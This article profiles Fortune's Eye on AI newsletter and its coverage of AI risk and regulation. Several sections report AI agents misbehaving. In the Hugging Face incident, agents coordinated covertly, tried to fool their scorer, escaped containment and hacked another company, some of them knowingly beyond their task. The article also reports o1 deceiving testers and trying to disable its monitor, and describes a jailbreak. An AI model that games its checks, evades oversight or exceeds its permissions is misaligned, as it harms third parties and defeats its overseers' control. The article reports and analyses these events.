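# Eye on AI, Fortune's newsletter on artificial intelligence

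## What Eye on AI is, who writes it and how an edition is made

*Eye on AI* is a free email newsletter about artificial intelligence from Fortune, the American business magazine that publishes the Fortune 500 ranking of the largest US companies. It comes out on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and each edition also appears on Fortune's website. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, leads it. The newsletter has no connection with Craig S. Smith's podcast of the same name.

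Fortune, which has published since 1930, aims the newsletter at people who work in business. According to Fortune's *Eye on AI* topic page, which lists the editions, the newsletter covers the companies that develop AI, how the Fortune 500 are dealing with it, and its effects on the economy and society. An edition opens with a signed lead essay, in which the writer may take a position. Shorter items follow, and most of them pass on news from elsewhere. The same writers also produce Fortune news stories and magazine features, which are separate from the newsletter, although editions often link to them. In the edition of 24 November 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, Kahn (2026) recommended a magazine package on the Singularity for which he had written the opening essay.

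### History and writers

Fortune announced Eye on AI on 18 March 2019 in Data Sheet, its technology newsletter. *Data Sheet—Intel's A.I. Plan Vs. Donald Trump's* (Lashinsky and Vanian, 2019) described a weekly digest of business-related AI articles with some opinion and original reporting, and gave readers a page of sample items. Jonathan Vanian, a Fortune reporter who covered business technology, would run it.

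The first edition went out eight days later. In *Eye on A.I.— Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) wrote about MARS, an invitation-only conference that Amazon's then chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs. The speakers had high hopes for AI in medicine and weather forecasting, but in conversation many attendees were more worried, for example about facial recognition that works less well on darker skin. Vanian's stated goal was to show readers where AI "excels and where it fails". Six regular sections followed the essay, and four survive in 2026 under nearly the same names: the news round-up, the research section, the links to Fortune's own stories and the closing item, "Brain Food". The other two were a column on personnel moves and "Cutting Through the Hype", which warned readers about exaggerated claims for products such as chatbots.

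Kahn was sharing the byline by 17 September 2019, according to an archive page for Fortune's *Brainstorm A.I.* coverage. By 12 November he had the sole byline, on *A.I. Is Everywhere—But Where Is Human Judgment?* (Kahn, 2019). According to SXSW London's *Jeremy Kahn* profile, he rejoined Fortune that year after eight years at Bloomberg, where he covered technology. He is now Fortune's AI editor and has written a book, *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* (2024).

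The newsletter was still weekly in January 2020. Vanian continued to share an occasional edition with Kahn, and the last one on Fortune's *Eye on AI* list for that period is from 23 February 2021. In *The ultimate guide to the state of today's A.I.*, from the edition of 21 January 2020, Kahn (2020) wrote that most AI researchers expected human-like general AI to take decades, if it came at all. His lead essay of November 2026 is about ways to slow AI development.

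By February 2025 there were two editions a week, which is what Fortune means when it calls the newsletter "biweekly". According to the bylines in Fortune's *Eye on AI* archive, Kahn wrote most Tuesday editions in early 2025, and Sage Lazzaro wrote the Thursday editions until 3 April. Sharon Goldman, an AI reporter who had come from the technology site VentureBeat, took over Thursdays the following week. Other Fortune journalists sometimes filled in, including Alexei Oreskovic on 6 May 2025. By May 2026 Beatrice Nolan had joined Kahn and Goldman in the rotation.

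Goldman has since left. Her last edition came out on 4 June 2026, and Roush (2026) reported her resignation six days later in *Fortune's Goldman departing to start new venture*. She started her own newsletter and podcast, which Roush (2026) described in *Goldman launches Ground Level AI* as appearing two or three times a week. In July, Fortune hired Emily Forlini from PCMag as senior AI reporter. She reports to Kahn, according to the staff announcement reprinted by Roush (2026) in *Fortune hires Forlini to cover AI*.

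The autumn 2026 editions carry three bylines. Kahn remains the lead writer. Nolan (2026) wrote the 17 September edition, *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*. Forlini (2026) wrote the 29 September edition, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, while Kahn was travelling.

### One edition, part by part

The edition of 1 September 2026 is typical of the current format. It opens with a six-line list of contents, followed by Kahn's lead essay, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The essay covers the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had just published two reports on the incident, one its own and one by the outside evaluators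 METR and Redwood Research.

In the essay, Kahn summarizes those reports, then argues that governments need an AI regulator with powers of investigation and that companies should guard against agents much as they guard against rogue employees. He cites no interviews of his own and uses public material: the two reports, a comparison that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network drew with air-crash investigations, and a long post on X by Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. Kahn adds his own judgement, in the first person. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message-board activity as the work of AI "civilizations", critics objected that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn accepts their point about responsibility but still defends the metaphor as imprecise yet useful to people without technical training.

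Other lead essays contain original reporting. Lazzaro's essay of 6 March 2025, labelled "Exclusive", covered an independent security audit of an Anthropic model, and Nolan's of 25 June 2026 covered the VivaTech trade fair in Paris.

A plug for Fortune's video show and a correction appear below Kahn's signature. The previous Thursday's edition had wrongly stated that Barret Zoph left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab after a dispute with its cofounder Mira Murati, when in fact the company had fired him. The correction identifies the error and the section it appeared in, and Kahn placed it above the news items, where a reader is likely to see it.

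The next section, "Fortune on AI", lists four headlines with bylines, which link to Fortune news stories by other reporters. Their subjects range from Apple's new chief executive to a bill that would tax AI use to pay for jobs. Newsletter readers get much of the magazine's own reporting through these links.

"AI in the News" is the longest of the short sections, with seven one-paragraph items. Six rely on other outlets, which Kahn names: three on Bloomberg News, one each on the New York Times and the Financial Times, and one on France 24 and the Guardian together. The seventh summarises a blog post in which Anthropic described a pause in some of its AI training. The items include some explanation as well as summary. One on a federal judge's ruling against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, for example, explains that the blacklisting stayed in force because the government had relied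 on a second statute, which only an appeals court can review.

For "Eye on AI Research", Kahn chose one paper, on a technique called Prefix Sliding. A model that reasons through a hard problem normally keeps all its intermediate work in memory, which becomes expensive. Prefix Sliding keeps only the original instructions and the most recent few thousand tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The researchers reported that existing models ran three times faster with no loss of performance. Kahn relayed their account, emphasizing cost, and quoted nobody outside the project.

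"AI Calendar" lists five events. Three are Fortune's own, each with a link to apply. The other two are a gathering in Berkeley called The Curve and NeurIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference.

"Brain Food" ends the edition with a more speculative item, here a New York Times story about machine consciousness researchers who had received emails supposedly from AI agents. Kahn explains why most of those interviewed thought the emails proved nothing about sentience, then describes the opposing worry that nobody could tell real consciousness from a good imitation, but he doesn't draw a conclusion.

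### How much is business and how much is policy

A single edition about a security disaster may not reflect the usual mix of topics. Fortune's topic page listed fourteen editions from 19 May to 2 July 2026, one for every Tuesday and Thursday. Two carry the label "AI" rather than "Newsletters", but they fall on the regular days. Grouped by the headline of the lead essay, the editions divide as follows.

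| Writer | Business and the economy | Policy and ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Nolan | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Goldman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Business editions thus make up nearly two thirds of the total. Their recurring subject is return on investment (ROI), or what a company gains from AI relative to what it spends. Kahn devoted two editions to it, and Nolan wrote one about companies that had started to examine what AI was costing them. The policy group covers Washington's new interest in regulation, the Pope's encyclical on AI, proposals for public ownership of AI companies, and, in two editions, the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models. Some classifications are debatable. For example, Nolan's VivaTech edition, counted here as business, also covered cybersecurity and European fears of dependence on foreign technology.

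None of the fourteen headlines is mainly about the safety of AI systems themselves. But the period ended before the Hugging Face incident, and Kahn's editions of 1 September and 24 November and Forlini's of 29 September all lead with safety. Three editions are too few to show whether the proportion has changed.

### Sponsors, conferences and independence

At the end of November 2026, the topic page that collects the editions still had the words "Presented By" above a sponsor's logo. The page does not give the sponsor's name in text, but the logo's file name begins with "SN", and its web address dates it to June 2026. The sponsor is probably ServiceNow, a company that sells AI software to large businesses and already finances another Fortune project. The web text of the 1 September edition does not mention a sponsor.

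That other project is AIQ, a set of articles, rankings and events about companies that use AI well. ServiceNow has a large, disclosed role in it. In a joint press release, Fortune and ServiceNow (2025) introduced the first AIQ ranking, of 50 companies, as "Sponsored by ServiceNow". The method started from ServiceNow's index of how ready organisations are for AI. The research firm ETR added survey data, with a final sample of 165 respondents. In the release, Kahn says the list shows companies in many industries beginning to find real value in AI. The 2026 ranking, of 75 companies, still draws on the index, as Fortune states at the top of the list.

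The newsletter promotes this work. The first two paragraphs of Forlini's 29 September 2026 edition cover the new ranking, the AIQ articles and the AIQ Summit two days later, but do not mention ServiceNow. Fortune's *AIQ Summit* page lists ServiceNow executives and Forlini among the speakers. The day after the summit, Fortune published *Inside ServiceNow's AIQ data, the widest gap between AI leaders and laggards* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a news story that draws on an interview with a ServiceNow employee. ServiceNow is therefore a sponsor, a supplier of data and a subject of coverage.

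The newsletter has been tied to the Brainstorm AI conferences since it was two months old, when Vanian (2019) opened an edition, *Eye on A.I.— Introducing Fortune's New Brainstorm A.I. Conference*, with Fortune's new event for executives. Kahn now co-chairs the conferences, the next of which begins in San Francisco on 7 December 2026. The newsletter advertises them and draws material from them. An edition of May 2025 consisted of Kahn's takeaways from Brainstorm AI in London, and another covered what he had learned in Singapore.

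The newest addition is Fortune AI Weekly, a video show that Kahn and Nolan host. Its first episode, Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026), took its title and main subject from Kahn's newsletter edition from five days earlier. Guests on later episodes have included executives of the AI company Cohere and the software company Celonis.

This creates a possible conflict of interest. Fortune takes money from at least one company that sells AI, and it relies on executives from companies the newsletter covers to attend its conferences. Kahn edits the coverage and co-chairs the conferences. A writer in that position might soften a criticism, or choose subjects that suit a sponsor, without being asked. In *ServiceNow Throws Money at Fortune to Jumpstart AI Spending*, Sam Whitmore (2025), who follows the press for Media Survey, called AIQ a branding exercise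 that let ServiceNow buy space in Fortune instead of pitching stories to it. He also noted that Fortune had hired Lazzaro, by then a freelancer, to write for the project.

Whitmore was criticising AIQ, not the newsletter, and there is no evidence that a sponsor has changed anything in an edition. Kahn's criticism of OpenAI shows some independence from the large AI developers, but it is a weak test of independence from ServiceNow, which is a different kind of company. The editions on ROI are a better test. In the edition of 28 May 2026, Kahn told readers that heavy AI use had never measured what counts, which is not a promotional message. But the AIQ Summit's stated theme is also the gap between spending on AI and getting value from it, so scepticism on this point does not necessarily conflict with the sponsor's interests.

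Fortune's disclosures are mostly labels: "Presented By" on the topic page, "Sponsored by ServiceNow" on the first AIQ list, and a line at the foot of its web pages saying that it may receive compensation for some links. Fortune does not explain in any of them what influence, if any, a sponsor has over coverage. The 2025 press release describes Fortune as "independently owned", but this refers to its ownership, not its relationship with advertisers. Time Inc.'s 2012 editorial guidelines are fuller and held Fortune's staff and freelancers to common journalistic standards, but Time Inc. no longer owns Fortune, so they are not evidence of its present policy.

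## How dangerous the newsletter says AI is

Kahn discusses the dangers of AI at length in his book *Mastering AI*, which he summarized for newsletter readers on 9 July 2024, the day of its US publication. His summary, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024), focused on risks he thought existing AI already posed. People who depend on AI may lose some of their memory, critical thinking and writing ability, and heavy use of chatbots may weaken their social skills. Without careful development and regulation, he wrote, AI will lower wages, concentrate corporate power and increase inequality. It will also make fraud, cybercrime and misinformation worse.

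Kahn treated existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally lasting catastrophe, separately. The usual concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Kahn called the chance of this "remote—but not completely nonexistent" and gave no figure. He thought it wise to spend some effort on removing the risk, as long as this did not displace work on nearer problems. His proposals also put nearer problems first. The most important is to keep human judgement and empathy central to decisions in policing, war, lending and welfare. He also wanted researchers to measure how well people perform with AI's help, instead of always comparing people against AI, and suggested a targeted robot tax to discourage companies from replacing workers.

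A week earlier Kahn had questioned whether superintelligence was worth pursuing. *A former OpenAI researcher sees a clear path to AGI this decade* (Kahn, 2024), the 2 July edition, compared two forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do every cognitive task as well as a person. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former researcher, expected computing power and better methods to improve AI by at least five orders of magnitude by 2027, enough to reach AGI and go beyond it. (Kahn converts this to a factor of 10,000, but five orders of magnitude is 100,000.) Sceptics such as the AI expert Gary Marcus replied that the faults of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came from their basic design and that larger models would still have them.

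Kahn did not choose between the forecasts, and in this edition he treated superintelligence as more of a distraction than a threat. He suggested worrying less about whether AGI would ever arrive, and asked for "AI factotums, not human facsimiles," meaning reliable software that complements human workers. His reasons were mainly commercial, since many companies were struggling to get a good return from the models they already had.

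He had been less sure a year before. Kahn (2023), in the 26 May edition, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, cited a survey in which about half of the researchers gave a greater than 10% chance that AI's impact would be "extremely bad", while a quarter put the chance at zero. "I am not sure who is right here," he wrote. He argued that any nonzero chance of extinction justified having at least a few smart people work on prevention, and allowed that the most sensible course might be to stop building more powerful systems until developers knew how to control them. His 2024 judgement of "remote" was firmer, and that edition did not explain what had made him more confident.

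### The Hugging Face incident

An incident that began during an OpenAI test in July 2026 prompted a much stronger warning from Kahn. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and intended to isolate them from one another and the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They reported that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate, a message board where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Unintended faults in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for a way to pass anyway.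 They expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. The company stated that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents gained nothing by cheating, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they feared. One team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board.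 Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. It called the incident a "warning shot".

The accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the interest was in the scorer. The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which excluded its safeguards and its response from their remit and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI models, which they described as often unreliable.

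In the edition of 1 September, Kahn wrote that more people should be "extremely concerned" about the attack "and what it portends". He agreed with the outside investigators about the motive, but added his own interpretation by calling the attack part of "an elaborate cover up". The phrase suggests that the agents were hiding from people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The main target of their deception was the scorer, a piece of software.

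Kahn took his comparison of agents to rogue employees from cybersecurity experts, who recommended limiting what each agent can reach and watching the network for suspicious activity in real time. He judged this more sensible than chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI model reads another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He argued that employers guard against dishonest staff without reading their minds and can do the same with agents. He also noted Greenblatt's complaint that the AI models used in the investigation often missed key details or got them wrong.

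That complaint is only partial evidence against monitoring, because reconstructing a week of activity by hundreds of agents is harder than flagging one suspicious step. OpenAI found that its monitors could detect rising rates of cheating during training, but only after staff had adjusted them with hindsight. Ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, which supports Kahn's preference, but the alarm came late, after the agents had got past the controls meant to isolate them.

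### More urgency, but no new estimate

Two weeks later, Kahn (2026) wrote about existential risk itself in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, the edition of 15 September. He described a week in which warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dominated the news. He wrote that politicians debating AI had previously talked about data centres, jobs, mental health and civil liberties, and hardly ever about AI killing people.

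Kahn explained the change by citing a Fortune news story by his colleague Nick Lichtenberg. According to the story, coverage of the Hugging Face incident and people's own experience of agents had made it acceptable to discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop them in time. Kahn thought that Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing had probably contributed too. He also reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both supported a coordinated slowdown. These points concern public attention and other people's fears, which can increase even if the danger has not.

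*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), his magazine feature for Fortune published on 21 November, also separates his opinion from those he reports. It defined the singularity as a hypothesized point at which AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark also said it had begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its "foothills". Kahn himself wrote that something does seem to be happening and that the label may be a matter of interpretation, but that the acceleration is beyond dispute.

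He supported the last point with figures from business and mathematics. The number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service had more than doubled, and in October OpenAI had published 722 AI-generated papers that addressed more than 370 open mathematical problems. The mathematics is better evidence of what AI can do, because many things besides AI affect how many companies people start. Neither figure shows whether people can keep such systems under control. In a July Fortune (2026) news story on Altman's remark, Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group doubted that the singularity had arrived and said that even the Hugging Face incident did not prove AI had become an independent intelligence.

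Kahn's language has clearly become more urgent. In the 2024 book edition he recalled ChatGPT's debut as "vertigo-inducing" because it raised questions about jobs, schools, misinformation and hostile machines. In the 2026 feature the vertigo comes from a feeling that the technology is moving too fast to control or understand. But "extremely concerned" describes how people should respond to one attack, and in the 1 September edition he offered no new assessment to replace "remote".

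The two statements are compatible. A person can think extinction unlikely and still be alarmed that agents under test broke into another company. Kahn had already listed cybercrime among present dangers in 2024, and the lessons he drew for companies from the incident were about network security. The visible change is in how much space he gives the largest risks, which took up two sentences near the end of a long list in 2024 and led editions in autumn 2026.

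### Those who think the risk smaller or larger

In *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, the edition of 14 June 2023, Kahn reported on a press event he attended in Paris, where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for dismissing extinction fears. LeCun's first main argument was that engineers make a technology safe while they build it. He said that asking about the safety of superintelligence now was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented and which later became one of the most reliable machines in existence. His second was that people would never give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in isolation. He agreed that large language models were unsafe, but expected developers to abandon them almost completely within a few years.

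Kahn found these views "bracing" and pointed out that Meta, which gave away many of its models, had a commercial interest in resisting regulation. He was harsher on the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay accused people worried about extinction of zealotry or self-interest. Kahn wrote that Andreessen attacked strawmen and was far too relaxed about the harm existing systems could do. Even in rejecting an optimist's essay, Kahn emphasized present dangers.

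LeCun's turbojet comparison still has force against anyone who claims to know how a future system will behave. His forecast about language models was wrong, as they remain the basis of the leading systems in late 2026. His argument from testing has also been weaker since July, because the Hugging Face incident happened during a test, in an environment that OpenAI had built to contain its models. No one died, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so LeCun could reply that testing had exposed the fault before release. But his argument only works if the test environment contains the model during the test.

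Other critics would say that Kahn's 2024 priorities were in the wrong order. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as saying that executives express this fear privately but use milder words with the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

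Coxon's strongest argument is about incentives. According to The Next Web's summary, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. The common reply that such warnings merely advertise how powerful the product is seems weak in Coxon's case, because he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested.

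If Hubinger's figure is roughly right, "some effort" is far too little, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction would outweigh most of the harms on Kahn's list. The disagreement therefore depends on that figure, which is a personal judgement. Hubinger knows the models and Anthropic's plans through his position, but there is no record of similar events from which anyone could calculate a rate.

Kahn's colleagues have treated these warnings differently. Nolan (2026) reported the resignation as news for Fortune in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The next day, in an opinionated article for Fortune, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. Goldman wrote the shorter items in the 9 July 2024 edition, and for its research section she chose a Princeton paper which argued that tests of AI agents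 may reward systems that do well on the test and badly in practice. Her choice hints at an emphasis on reliability, but a single edition does not establish that she views the risk differently. Nolan's editions of May to July 2026 mostly led with business, which reveals little about how dangerous she thinks AI is.

Gary Marcus accepts that the insiders are sincere but doubts that they are right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that superintelligence does not yet exist, and that even combined with a wish to take over, it would not be enough to cause extinction. He wrote that someone still has to explain how machines would kill every last person despite human resistance, and that he had never seen a sophisticated answer. He also argued that talk of doom is itself harmful, because each alarm attracts more investment and makes the leading companies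 more powerful. His demand for an explanation is fair, and it applies most strongly to confident short-term predictions. His claim about investment is harder to assess, since investors also had ordinary commercial reasons to back these companies. Marcus's priorities are close to those of Kahn, who worried in 2024 that extinction fears might take attention from present harms, but Marcus goes further and thinks these fears have made matters worse.

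### Describing agents in human terms

Marcus and Kahn disagreed more directly about how to describe the Hugging Face incident. Dwarkesh Patel's essay presented it as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) observed that this word appears in neither of the two reports. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objections. Seth wrote that agents do not feel, want or die, and that saying they do distracts from the lax safeguards that let the attack happen, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages campaigns for AI rights. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who blamed the race between AI companies, in which security gets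 in the way of leading.

Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without words for intention and collaboration. He has a point about some of those words. Wijk and colleagues also wrote that agents "believed" the scorer would check their methods, and without that word it is hard to explain why the agents kept going when they already had the answers they needed. Seth's objection is stronger against "died" and "felt", which imply life and experience and don't help explain the attack.

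Kahn defended the metaphor because it helped people without technical training understand the attack, and he wanted more of them to worry about it. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) also attributed the essay's appeal to how easy it was to understand. Kahn did not answer the objection that a vivid metaphor can teach people the wrong causes. In his own essay, the metaphor did not draw attention away from OpenAI's responsibility, because he also asked why the company's security was so poor, why it had not stopped the test sooner and why about 10% of the logs were missing, which readers who saw only Patel's version might not have thought to ask.

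Fortune had already published the opposite view in an article of 7 August, which argued that phrases such as "going rogue" are convenient for AI companies because the public will hold people less responsible if it thinks agents act on their own (Fortune, 2026). Kahn also uses "rogue", but he compares agents to employees and so still holds the company responsible for deciding what an agent can access and for monitoring what it does.

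## Its case for binding rules on AI companies

Kahn has built the newsletter's case for regulation gradually since 2023, usually in response to events. He first argued that competition leads AI companies to neglect their voluntary safety commitments, which no law enforces. In 2026 he added that the US government had begun to control AI models without published rules, which he also considered a bad way to govern them. He wants Congress to set out a process in law, and he wants a regulator that can demand evidence. Opponents reply that such rules would slow American companies down or protect the largest ones from competition.

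### Promises that nobody enforces

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kahn (2023) listed their weaknesses in the 25 July edition, *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already public, so they did nothing about malware or misinformation made with existing systems. The companies were already doing some of what they promised. They also agreed to security testing "in part by independent experts" without saying who would choose the experts. If a company broke a commitment, the government could do little except shame it publicly.

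Kahn paid most attention to the companies' promise to consider the security risks before releasing a model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its output. Meta already gave away the weights of some models, and anyone who has them can adjust them to remove a model's safeguards. Meta told Kahn that openness lets a wide community find and fix vulnerabilities, but he concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of an open model. This is a fair criticism of the pledge, but it also applies to the binding rules he prefers. Congress could forbid an American company to release weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or stop a foreign company from publishing its own.

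In *Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe*, the edition of 17 December 2024, Kahn (2024) discussed the companies' own safety tests. OpenAI had released its o1 model with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that o1 sometimes used deception to reach a goal and occasionally tried to disable the system monitoring it. But OpenAI had kept improving o1 during the tests, so the card did not describe the version it released. A pseudonymous employee answered that OpenAI retests any significantly more capable version, but outsiders could not check this claim. Kahn contrasted this with medicine, where a company that alters an approved drug must show the US drug regulator that the drug is still safe.

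The same edition reported safety grades from seven experts appointed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Anthropic did best with a C. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+, and Meta got an F, largely because it publishes its models' weights. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Kahn that the law requires a sandwich shop to meet more safety standards than an AI company. He hoped regular grading would make the companies compete on safety. In a later round, the institute moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, and three companies failed. These results offer limited support for Tegmark's hope, since a company can rise in a ranking because others got worse.

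The best evidence for Kahn's first point came in spring 2025, when he and Nolan reported for Fortune that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. In the 15 April edition, *AI industry 'timelines' to human-like AGI are getting shorter*, Kahn (2025) described this as an apparent breach of Google's 2023 commitments. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model months late. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut some testers' time from weeks or months to a few days. Kahn called the situation a market failure, because each company gains from releasing quickly while everyone shares the risk.

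These cases show that companies fail to keep safety promises when breaking them has few consequences, though none shows that a missing report led to harm. Kahn doubted that the US government would step in, because it wanted to reach AGI before China, but he thought Trump might change his mind after mass job losses or several damaging accidents. The government did intervene the following year, though without the legislation Kahn wanted.

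### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

The first intervention grew out of contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the agreement to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on wording that allowed "any lawful purpose". When the talks collapsed at the end of February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation intended for technology that could help a foreign adversary sabotage defence systems. It had never before applied the label to an American company. OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused and signed its own deal.

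Kahn (2026), in *The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was the first real test*, the edition of 3 March, drew three questions from the dispute:

- Who should control how a democratic society uses AI?
- How should they exercise that control?
- What should happen to a company that disagrees with the government?

Kahn thought most Americans might agree in principle that elected officials should decide how AI is used. But Congress had passed no AI law in the three years since ChatGPT appeared, and many people distrusted the administration's view of what was legal. Kahn considered contract negotiations a poor substitute for democratic government, though perhaps better than nothing, and called on Congress to act. He also warned that the Pentagon was coming close to nationalization by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply a model on the Pentagon's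 terms. He accepted that the government could cancel a $200 million contract, but thought that a label which might cut Anthropic off from every Pentagon contractor was a punishment for dissent.

A court has since supported Kahn's answer to the third question. In the 1 September edition, he reported that federal judge Rita Lin had found that the Pentagon ignored required procedures and retaliated against Anthropic, violating the company's rights to free speech and due process. His answer to the first question is less complete, because he did not say what Congress should decide about surveillance or weapons.

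### The Fable and Mythos dispute

The second intervention took two of Anthropic's models off the market. In *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune news story of 18 June, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed how this happened from conversations with more than half a dozen people on various sides, most of them unnamed. Two people familiar with Amazon described its part, and a person familiar with Anthropic described the lack of warning before the government's ultimatum. The White House did not respond to Fortune's questions, so readers have little of the administration's side on that point.

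In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, to a small group of American companies so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, which officials approved, and then told them it had added about 50. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release.

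That release was Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, which Anthropic launched for general use on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the flaw but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

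The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune news story, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight.

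Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other available models could do the same things. Officials disagreed, and talks in Washington stalled on 16 June. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable on 30 June. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common way to grade jailbreaks. A Fortune news story (2026) reported Lutnick's explanation that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

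### Licensing without published rules

While the models were still offline, Kahn (2026) wrote in the 16 June edition, *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, that the United States now had a "mandatory licensing regime" that was "ad hoc and opaque". He quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who said the requirements were secret, changed constantly and fell hardest on organisations the administration disliked. Kahn supported Anthropic's request for a transparent process based on a statute. He admitted that Congress would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before the government could block it, which is hard because the same skills help attackers and defenders.

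In mid-June, the evidence did not yet justify the word "mandatory". The government had stopped one company's models after release, but no general rule required developers to get permission first. An executive order that Trump had issued earlier that month invited them to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), a Fortune news story of 22 July, quoted a clause in the order saying that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Because this involved a second company, it became more reasonable to speak of de facto licensing, in which the government controls which models may be released even though no law sets out the rules.

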